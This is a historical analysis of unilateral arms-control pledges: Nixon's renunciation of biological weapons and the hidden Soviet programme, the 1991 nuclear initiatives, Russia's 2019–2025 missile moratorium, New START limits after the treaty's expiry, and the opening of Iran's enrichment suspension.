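Biological weapons spread germs, or the poisons that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. Work on them is hard to monitor because a laboratory growing anthrax, unlike a nuclear explosion, gives off nothing that a distant instrument can record. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States kept its word, and in 1972 governments signed a treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union signed it too, while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The case shows that a state can keep its promise, and even get a treaty, without changing what its rival does. People disagree about whether the renunciation succeeded, usually because some are judging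 American conduct or the treaty and others are judging Soviet conduct.

### What Nixon gave up

Nixon renounced every form of biological warfare, even in retaliation, but renounced only the first use of chemical weapons. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records the formal decision, which kept a chemical arsenal to deter attack and to retaliate. It also required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to call the biological side "The Biological Research Program". Research on defence could continue, including immunisation, safety measures and ways to stop disease from spreading. Nixon asked the Pentagon how to dispose of the existing biological stocks, and in February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that organisms make.

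The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill trace the decision to a policy review that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, began in May 1969. The president's scientific advisers reported that biological agents acted slowly and unpredictably, stored poorly and had little use on the battlefield. The National Security Council found their value for retaliation "not great", since the country had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. The stock of agents and delivery systems was also limited. Protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had made the subject embarrassing, and a renunciation could ease some of the pressure.

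The United States also had a selfish reason to want biological weapons gone. A nuclear power has nothing to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states can copy, and in 1964 the CIA had concluded that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical capability.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, interviewed for PBS's *Plague War*, called the American programme very extensive, with facilities in Maryland, Utah and Arkansas. Trials on land and at sea had convinced the Army that it could carry out a large-scale attack. So Nixon gave up a weapon that probably worked but that he did not need. That made the promise easy to keep, but Moscow could learn little about American intentions from it, because American generals had never much liked the weapon.

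### What the Soviet Union was shown and told

The United States began destroying its biological weapons in July 1971 and finished the following year. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal, and the government published more about its research. The country could not recover what it had spent on the arsenal, but it still had its scientists, laboratories and a growing biotechnology industry, so it could have started again.

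In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, accepted an invitation to see former Army facilities that were being converted into laboratories of the National Cancer Institute. Three other officials went with him. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, draws on a report of the visit by the journalist Nicholas Wade. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit was superficial.

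He had a point, even if no visit would have satisfied him. The Americans had chosen what to show. Patton and Podvig's random draws need a complete list of sites, and nobody had a complete list of the American laboratories where such work could take place. A tour could show that weapons work had stopped in one building, but not whether it had moved to another. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute for the study of the United States, later told interviewers that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances no matter what the Americans did to prove them.

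Some Americans were meanwhile encouraging that disbelief. As Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". That is a mild way to put it. **While the White House was trying to convince Moscow that the renunciation was real, another part of the government was telling Moscow that it was fake.**

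The best evidence that the United States kept its promise is that Soviet intelligence, which had a strong motive to find a secret American programme, never found one between 1971 and 1992, according to Leitenberg. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American research on biological weapons continued after 1969. Nixon had expressly allowed defensive research, so part of the dispute is about what to call the work.

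### How the treaty came about

Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1968 and submitted a draft in August 1969, three months before Nixon announced the renunciation. His decision put the United States behind the existing British proposal, which Washington could hardly have championed while keeping its own arsenal.

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that this position was shifting, and by the end of March 1971 Moscow had proposed a draft covering only biological weapons. On 5 August 1971 the two superpowers presented identical texts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*), and it entered into force in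 March 1975.

Bidgood and Revill reasonably credit the renunciation with building momentum for the Biological Weapons Convention, but both governments also had other motives. The Soviet Union had fallen out with China and wanted better relations with the United States. Both governments cared far more about limiting nuclear missiles, and a quick agreement on biological weapons helped prepare for one on missiles. In private, Nixon was dismissive of the convention.

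The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification. It does not list forbidden germs or set numerical limits. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on whether its owner intends to use it for vaccines or for weapons.

By Leitenberg's account, the British draft had also banned research and included on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions. The final treaty had no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty made the American promise a legal duty but added no way to check compliance, and a state that planned to cheat gave up almost nothing by signing.

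### The programme behind the signature

Leitenberg dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, then just emerging in the West, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to treatment.

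A new 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the Soviet programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health all had facilities, and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat managed much of the research. The programme had between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, and tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. It employed tens of thousands of people, according to a New York Review of Books review of a memoir by Ken Alibek, one of the programme's directors.

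By 1990 the Soviet programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, although the weapons in storage still used strains that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The military's bombers and bomblets could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

The military's capability was far larger than its peacetime stocks suggested. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production on order, and together they could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year.

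The Soviet leadership classified its biological weapons programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the programme, unlike nuclear weapons, was about to become illegal. Biopreparat disguised the work as civilian. A 1974 government decree also promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which was valuable to the Soviet economy and provided an innocent explanation for new biological laboratories.

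The Soviet programme was nearly exposed in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The military closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. American officials suspected the truth, but the outbreak did not prove it, because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock.

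Proof of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, who defected to Britain when the treaty was seventeen years old. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October 1989, while Zilinskas puts it in March. In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked Moscow to end the programme, and over the next sixteen months their leaders and diplomats raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes internal documents in which the Soviet leadership debated how to keep up the cover story.

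Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. After more defections, Russia agreed that September to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories. Negotiators argued over the details until 1996 and then gave up. Western governments had responded to the discovery of the Soviet programme with protests, at a time when they also needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and arms cuts. Better detection would have deterred the Soviet government only if it had also expected a serious response.

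### Whether American restraint caused the build-up

The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme within about two years of Nixon's announcement, so the renunciation may have prompted the expansion. Soviet leaders might have believed the renunciation and seen a chance to get ahead, or they might have disbelieved it and thought they had to keep up.

The case that the Soviets disbelieved the American renunciation is easier to document. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, that they all had to attend KGB briefings. The briefers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. They usually claimed that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which nobody could refute by visiting a closed laboratory.

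The American deception may have contributed to the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the two historians thought false American stories had led Moscow at least to increase its production of anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg, citing interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the stories led Moscow to expand one part of a programme it would have built anyway. The deception does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but these date from long after the decision, and the papers that would settle the matter are still secret.

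There is good evidence that the Soviet programme had causes other than the American renunciation. The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, when neither the United States nor Germany had a programme. A secret decree of August 1967, which Garthoff found mentioned in a Soviet archive, called for preparations to match what Moscow took to be a large American effort. The decree came more than two years before Nixon's announcement, when the United States still had an active programme.

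By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was producing so little that, according to Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, the military considered ending it. Soviet biology had also not recovered from the decades when Stalin and Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. The programme was revived by Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist, and his ally General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological work for years. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western science and thought the military would provide it. He is reported to have said that the Central Committee would ignore ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

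Smirnov had to persuade officers who thought that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened the officers' case, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. He thinks Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying. Zilinskas makes plain that much of this is inference, because nobody who took part in the Soviet decision has spoken openly about it.

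If the inference is right, American restraint hindered the programme's supporters more than it helped them, because they had to explain it away. An open American programme would have given Smirnov a better argument than a supposed secret one, especially since the Soviet military habitually copied American weapons. The renunciation did not stop the Soviet build-up, and the false reports may have added to it, but there is little evidence that restraint caused it.

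### Telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory

A biological weapons programme is harder to monitor than a nuclear one, which needs rare materials and conspicuous facilities. Because germs multiply, a biological programme can start from a small sample, and it can grow them in the same tanks that manufacturers use for vaccines. The tanks fit inside an ordinary building, where satellites cannot see what they contain. Even a visitor who sees the tanks may not learn what they will hold next month.

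Research is harder still to classify, because offence and defence need much of the same knowledge. The Soviet institute later based at Kirov, for example, was at the centre of the early weapons programme, but its scientists also developed excellent anthrax vaccines. To test one, they infected vaccinated sheep, rabbits and guinea pigs with virulent anthrax. Soviet vets gave the animal vaccine to 140 million animals in 1960, and annual deaths from anthrax among livestock fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500. A visitor shown only this work would have correctly concluded that the institute was a valuable public health laboratory, but would have missed its role in the weapons programme.

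One official aim of Soviet defensive research was to assess the damage that various enemy "recipes" could do, and since the surest way to assess a recipe is to make it, defensive work could look like weapons work. The same ambiguity troubled Soviet readers of American documents. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited American defence budgets as evidence that the Pentagon had paid for work on plague resistant to antibiotics. A defender might want such a strain to find out which drugs still worked, while an attacker would want it because it is harder to treat. Limits on AI research run into a similar difficulty, since an experiment that makes a model safer can also make it more capable.

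Christopher Park, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, accepts that openness cannot show that a country has no biological weapons programme, but he sees a more modest role for it. A state could publish its military doctrine and training materials, because an army that planned to use biological weapons on a large scale would have to train many soldiers to do it. It could also explain who reviews its defensive research and how they keep it from becoming offensive, without revealing the research itself.

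The Soviet case suggests that the first of these would detect less than hoped. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and Zilinskas found that neither of the two resulting volumes contains the word "biological". The Soviet Union had prepared to produce thousands of tons of germs, yet few people even in the General Staff seem to have known about it. Park could reply that such an army would have used the weapons badly, but that would not show that the Soviet Union was complying.

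After 1991, American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. Foreigners who entered the buildings through these programmes became confident that the work there was now legitimate. Russia's three main military laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and in 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was still no way of knowing whether they continued an offensive programme.

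## Warheads and missiles: the exchange of 1991 and Russia's moratorium of 2019 to 2025

Outsiders find nuclear warheads hard to count, even though warheads, unlike germs, do not multiply and cannot be passed off as vaccines. Many are small enough to travel by lorry, and satellites cannot see how many a bunker holds. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up thousands of warheads without agreeing on any inspections, and both withdrew large numbers. In 2019 Russia promised not to be the first to deploy a class of missile, again without agreed inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing that pledge for three years, and Russia dropped it in 2025.

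### What Bush announced

The exchange of 1991, now known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield. They include artillery shells, mines, depth bombs and warheads for short-range missiles. No treaty limited tactical warheads at the time, and none does now. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed on 31 July 1991, limited the long-range weapons that each country could use to strike the other's homeland.

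On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroy many of them and put the rest in central storage. It would take its strategic bombers off alert, along with the intercontinental missiles that START was due to eliminate. Bush also cancelled a new short-range missile for bombers and the mobile versions of two intercontinental missiles.

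According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the naval pledge applied under "normal circumstances", so the United States implicitly kept the right to send the weapons back to sea in a crisis. Accounts of what the American package contained also differ. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* includes a cut of about two-thirds in the stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs, but Bidgood and Revill's list of the measures Bush announced that evening does not.

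Bush said he would go ahead whether or not Moscow responded, and he invited it to take similar steps. This follows Osgood's scheme, except that Osgood wanted the first concessions to be small, and Bush began by scrapping whole categories of weapon.

Bush could do this because his own forces hardly wanted the weapons. The Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and some NATO members were pressing to have the weapons in Europe withdrawn. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told NATO's secretary general that one of the cancelled missiles was "a terrible program". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was less enthusiastic because he and his staff thought tactical weapons stationed abroad were essential for reassuring allies, but Bush had plainly made up his mind.

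The concession was therefore cheap for the United States, and so a weak signal, as Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had been. It was still worth a lot to the other side. Moscow had long wanted fewer American tactical weapons in Europe, and NTI's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, an overview from a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, describes the Soviet government as seeing a chance to get what it wanted. It would have preferred a negotiated agreement. **Gorbachev did not need to trust Bush's motives to see that thousands of weapons were about to leave.**

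### How Moscow heard of the plan and what it answered

On the morning of 27 September, James Collins, who was running the US embassy in Moscow, contacted Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev. Collins met Gorbachev later that morning, briefed him on the plan and seems to have left a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to discuss the details and gauge his reaction. He also informed NATO allies and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, with whom he had never before discussed an arms-control initiative. He then announced the plan on television.

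Gorbachev had even less notice of the proposals than Reagan had of the Soviet test moratorium in 1985. But he had a diplomat in the room and President Bush on the telephone, so he could ask what the proposals meant before he had to react in public.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October in much the same way, with a call to Bush, a written text and a television address an hour later. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. The Soviet Union would move tactical weapons from surface ships, multipurpose submarines and land-based naval aircraft into central storage, and withdraw the warheads of its air-defence missiles from the troops. It would destroy some weapons from both groups. Gorbachev also took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads, and promised to retire three more missile submarines with a total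 of 48 launchers. He stopped work on a small mobile intercontinental missile and announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

Gorbachev also offered to destroy all tactical naval weapons and put the bombs and missiles of tactical aircraft into storage if the United States did the same.

Bush announced a second round of cuts on 28 January 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Yeltsin led an independent Russia. Yeltsin responded the next day by confirming Gorbachev's pledges and replacing the promise to destroy "some" weapons with fractions: a third of the sea-based weapons, half of the air-defence warheads and half of the air-launched weapons. He offered to store the other half of the air-launched weapons if the United States reciprocated.

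### Why the answer came quickly

Relations were far better than in 1985. The two governments had signed START two months earlier, after nearly a decade of talks, and in May 1991 they had finished destroying the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. They had cooperated against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Bush had known Gorbachev since 1985, when he was Reagan's vice-president. In July 1991 the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance in Eastern Europe, formally dissolved, which removed most of the reason for keeping nuclear artillery ready for a war in Germany.

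Even so, Chernyaev recorded that many senior Soviet politicians and officers doubted that the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. The officers also defended their own services. Gorbachev's government seriously considered scrapping all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

The prospect of savings may have helped persuade the doubters, because the Soviet economy was collapsing. Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who dealt with the defence industry, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, which Bidgood and Revill convert to roughly $263 million at the time. Kataev dated his paper 16 October, eleven days after the speech, so it can't have persuaded anyone beforehand, but it does suggest what officials hoped to gain. Bush wanted savings too, since the federal deficit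 had reached $200 billion in 1990.

Both countries had also largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, so neither had to interrupt a major programme midway, as the United States would have had to do in 1985. The Gulf War had just shown that American precision weapons could perform some of the missions once assigned to small nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill are cautious about how much this mattered. As part of their evidence, they write that the Soviet Union seems to have had no new strategic missiles under development, which is odd because Gorbachev promised to halt work on one.

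Fear about who controlled the Soviet warheads is the best-documented American motive. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in a villa in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, but for a time civilian leaders lost control of the nuclear arsenal. Bush told Americans that he didn't believe they had been in greater danger of attack, but thought that more could be done to keep Soviet weapons safe. Bidgood and Revill found no clear evidence that the same fear shaped Gorbachev's reply, even though he was the one detained.

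These causes all favored the same outcome, so the case cannot show which of them was necessary, but it is hard to credit the announcement alone. Bidgood and Revill conclude that two rivals must already trust each other a fair amount to read such a signal correctly, which limits how much a unilateral step can do for rivals who have no trust.

### What the two governments carried out

The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons abroad in 1991, most of them assigned to NATO. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States finished the withdrawals in 1992 and the destruction in 2003. It destroyed around 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, along with all its nuclear depth bombs. By the mid-1990s it had fewer than 1,000 tactical weapons left.

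The Soviet side's first step was difficult but succeeded. In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all tactical nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992. The Soviet Union broke up days later, but all three kept the promise. Their new governments could report whether the weapons had left, which gave outsiders a source independent of Moscow.

Nobody had that advantage with the depots inside Russia. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, and the gap between them was almost twice the number of tactical weapons that the United States had abroad. Russia has published little about what it destroyed. In 2005 it told a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, in central storage. Two years later Colonel-General Vladimir Verkhovtsev gave some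 percentages, which can be set beside the original promises:

| Weapons | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 | Verkhovtsev, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces: shells, mines, missile warheads | Destroy all | Confirmed | Russia "committed itself" to complete removal; no figure |
| Air-defence warheads | Store, destroy some | Destroy half | Cut by 60 per cent |
| Naval weapons | Store, destroy some | Destroy a third | Cut by 30 per cent, on nuclear submarines |
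| Air-launched weapons | Store those of tactical aircraft if the United States did so | Destroy half | Cut by 50 per cent |

Most of the figures match the promises closely, although 30 per cent is slightly less than a third. But the percentages mean little because outsiders don't know the starting number. A cut of one half would leave 6,000 weapons on the lowest estimate of the arsenal and almost 11,000 on the highest. Verkhovtsev described a commitment but gave no result for the ground forces, whose weapons Gorbachev had promised to destroy completely.

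Russia did cut deeply. The Arms Control Association put its non-strategic arsenal at about 1,850 weapons in 2017, some 85 per cent below the lowest estimate for 1991. Russia would probably have retired many of these warheads anyway, because they were ageing and it had less money. Still, Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, has reason to call the initiatives "very successful". In *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, he recommends them as a precedent for parallel pledges today.

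The exchange also had effects beyond tactical weapons. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, Gorbachev's one-year pause in nuclear testing prompted the bill that halted American tests in 1992. The initiatives made it easier to reach a second START treaty and to work together on securing Russian nuclear material.

The governments never turned the tactical cuts into a treaty. In 1997 they agreed to explore measures on tactical weapons, but no measures followed. By 2005 Russia was refusing further talks until the United States removed its remaining nuclear bombs from Europe. The United States replied that all of NATO would have to decide whether to remove them.

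### The dispute over Russia's ground forces

The two governments made their 1991 pledges in speeches, which is partly why the exchange moved quickly. They did not have to negotiate what counted as "eliminating" a warhead or as "central storage", and they did little to define these terms afterwards. When doubts arose, they had no agreed text to consult.

In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had become of its nuclear artillery, mines, air-defence warheads and naval aircraft weapons. That year a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all of its pledges. By 2020 the United States assessed that Russia was breaking its pledge about the ground forces by keeping nuclear warheads for short-range missiles such as the SS-26, which can also carry conventional explosives.

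Outsiders can identify an SS-26 missile in a photograph, but they cannot tell from it whether a nuclear warhead for the missile sits in a depot. The missile therefore shows that Russia could arm its ground forces with nuclear weapons again, while the accusation rests on intelligence about the warheads, and the American government keeps most of that intelligence secret. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the 2020 report for offering little evidence for its charges and noted that the administration making them was itself leaving arms-control agreements.

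The accusation has come and gone. The Arms Control Association found no such concerns in the 2017 edition of the U.S. State Department's compliance report. The 2023 edition, *Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments*, has a chapter on the initiatives. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, has no such chapter and goes straight from New START to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reports don't show whether Russian conduct changed, the American evidence changed, or Washington only changed what it chose to complain about. Under a treaty, the United States would have had to raise a breach formally and Russia would have had to answer.

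### Russia's pledge after the INF Treaty

Russia's missile moratorium grew out of an American accusation that it had violated the INF Treaty. From 2013 American officials told Moscow that it had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the 500 kilometres the treaty allowed. By the American account, Russia pretended for years not to know which missile they meant. It acknowledged the missile only after a White House official named it publicly in November 2017, and then said its range was legal. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced it would leave the treaty, which ended that August.

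On 2 February President Vladimir Putin told his foreign and defence ministers that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles in Europe or anywhere else until American missiles of the same kind appeared in the region concerned. He added the condition "if we develop weapons of this kind", which implied that Russia did not yet have any. The United States disputed this, and a government that accepted the pledge as worded would have come close to accepting that the 9M729 was legal.

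Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile analyst, describes what followed in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. In September 2019 Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries, the European Union and NATO to explain the moratorium, and said he was open to discussing ways of verifying that the missiles were absent from chosen regions. In October 2020 he repeated the pledge and tried to deal with the cruise missile by saying that Russia had not deployed it in the European part of the country. He also said Russia was ready for mutual checks and inspections, and acknowledged that the end of the treaty had created problems in Asia and the Pacific as well.

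Western governments had set out their objection before Putin made the offer. In November 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, wrote that there were no new American missiles in Europe "but there are new Russian missiles". The alliance demanded that Russia verifiably destroy all its 9M729 systems. If Stoltenberg was right, a joint freeze would have stopped NATO from answering a missile that Russia already had. Reagan's officials had objected to a joint halt in testing on similar grounds.

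Russia's attempt at openness did not help either. On 23 January 2019, shortly before the treaty collapsed, its defence ministry held a display of the 9M729 and invited foreign representatives. Stefanovich regrets that the United States and most NATO governments seem to have ignored the event. The Americans replied that they had not asked for it, and that Russia had shown a launcher and a canister but no missile. More seriously, even showing the missile could not have settled the dispute, which was about how far it had flown, because a stationary display cannot show that.

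The inspections offered in 2020 were a better idea, since inspectors could have checked whether the missile was absent from a particular base. They would have needed to keep coming back, because its launcher is mobile and could return after they left. They also could not have shown how many missiles Russia kept elsewhere. These limits were reasons to negotiate the terms of the inspections, but the United States expressed no interest in doing so until early 2022. Tong Zhao, in another annex to the same study, argues that governments rarely gain by ignoring a rival's unilateral proposal and would do better to ask the rival hard questions about it. The questions were obvious in this case, and even a Russian refusal to answer them would have been informative.

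Russia's foreign ministry announced the end of the moratorium on 4 August 2025. By then the United States had developed and tested ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges, set up army units to use them and sent some abroad temporarily. Putin had pledged to keep the moratorium until American missiles appeared in the region concerned. He had never said whether a temporary deployment would count, and Russia itself decided when his condition had been met.

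### Whether the pledge held anything back

Stefanovich believes that the moratorium did some good although nobody joined it. He finds that Russia did not deploy such missiles on any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, and thinks the pledge somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. Rabia Akhtar, writing about India and Pakistan in the same annex, similarly argues that unilateral steps in general may never lead to a treaty but can gain time and make a rival more predictable for a while.

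A competing explanation is that Russia had already deployed the missile it wanted. On that view, Russia broke the moratorium on the day it began, and the moratorium covered only weapons that Russia had not built. Russia's definition of the freeze excluded the missile that its rivals most wanted to stop. Stefanovich's finding does not refute this explanation, because he and NATO disagree about what to count.

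Stefanovich himself mentions another explanation, that Russia lacked the technology and factories to build these missiles in quantity. Taken too far, this contradicts the first explanation, because a country that had deployed the 9M729 could evidently build at least one such missile. The two explanations can both be true if Russia had some of these cruise missiles and was still working on longer-range ballistic ones.

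The history of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, is consistent with that account. Russia first fired one in combat in November 2024, though Stefanovich counts the launch as a test, not a deployment. Russia ended the moratorium nine months later and put the Oreshnik on duty in Belarus in December 2025. It may have held back a usable missile until American deployments changed its mind, or it may have observed the moratorium only until it had a missile ready to deploy. The dates fit both explanations. The moratorium had never restricted development, so Russia could prepare to leave it while still observing it.

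American behaviour does not help to isolate the moratorium's effect either. The Pentagon began research on missiles of this type only in late 2017 and started making parts for tests in February 2019, so for the first years after the treaty ended, the United States had little to deploy in Europe whatever Russia promised. The calm that Stefanovich credits to the moratorium may owe a good deal to the fact that both countries were still building their missiles.

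Russia would have given stronger evidence of restraint if it had visibly kept a stock of finished missiles in storage. The initiatives of 1991 came closer to that standard, because the weapons already existed and at least some of the withdrawals had witnesses. With the moratorium of 2019, Russia asked other governments to give it credit for not deploying weapons that, by its own account, it had not made. The pledge may still have been sincere, but a sceptical government could learn very little from six years of apparent compliance.

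### The New START limits after the treaty

Russia's most recent offer concerned weapons whose existence was not in doubt. New START, the successor agreement of 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers, deployed or not. Russia's suspension of the treaty in February 2023 ended the inspections but not the ceilings. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a working verification arrangement for the first time since 1972.

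Without inspectors, the American government could judge Russia's compliance only roughly. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2025) quotes a report to Congress in which the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had complied in 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the warhead limit, but thought Russia had stayed near the limit for most of that year and might at times have gone over it "by a small number".

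Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but a missile carrying three warheads looks much the same from above as one carrying four. Under the treaty, inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Without these inspections, the United States could still detect a large build-up but not a small one. A few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two arsenals of this size, but they could still damage trust. The State Department called the possibility of extra warheads a serious compliance concern.

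On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the New START limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, to leave time to negotiate a replacement. The United States did not accept, and the treaty expired before the two governments had opened talks on a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*. Some people in Washington had been calling for a rethink of the limits because China, which no such treaty binds, is enlarging its nuclear forces. For them, the problem with the Russian offer was that it did not cover China, which would remain true even if Russia kept its word.

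After the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow would continue to respect the limits if Washington did. A questioner then asked Christopher Yeaw, the official who had presented the American case about the alleged Chinese test, whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep to them. Yeaw said he knew of none, according to the Antiwar.com report *State Department Official*.

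Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally, which he took as grounds for optimism. But they may simply not have decided what to do yet, since adding warheads to missiles takes time and money, and a government that takes no action will stay under the limits for a while. Lavrov's condition also requires Russia to judge whether the United States is keeping to the limits, and Russia has no inspectors at American bases. If either side began adding stored warheads to its existing missiles, the other would probably not be sure of it until the number was large.

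## Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment as an opening term of negotiation

Iran negotiated its freeze on uranium enrichment with Britain, France and Germany, whereas Russia set the terms of its missile moratorium alone. The three European countries accepted a written text in November 2004 and promised something in return. Iran also let international inspectors monitor its declared sites, which the nuclear powers have mostly not done for their own moratoria on fissile material. The freeze still broke down within a year, as an earlier, looser one had.

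### How enrichment works

Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A mill turns uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges then spin the gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so a plant links many of them into a cascade.

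Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent, according to Business Today's *Iran may transfer enriched uranium to third country*. The same centrifuges can make both, and most of the work is in the early stages of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent reduces that number to 24, and enriching it to 60 per cent reduces it to less than one. A country with a stock of 60 per cent uranium has therefore done nearly all the work of making bomb material.

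The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members enrich uranium for civilian use if they accept inspections by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran had hidden much of its programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes how Iran bought centrifuge drawings from a secret network in 1987 and later tested centrifuges with unreported uranium at a company in Tehran. In September 2003, a year after the programme became public, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to suspend enrichment.

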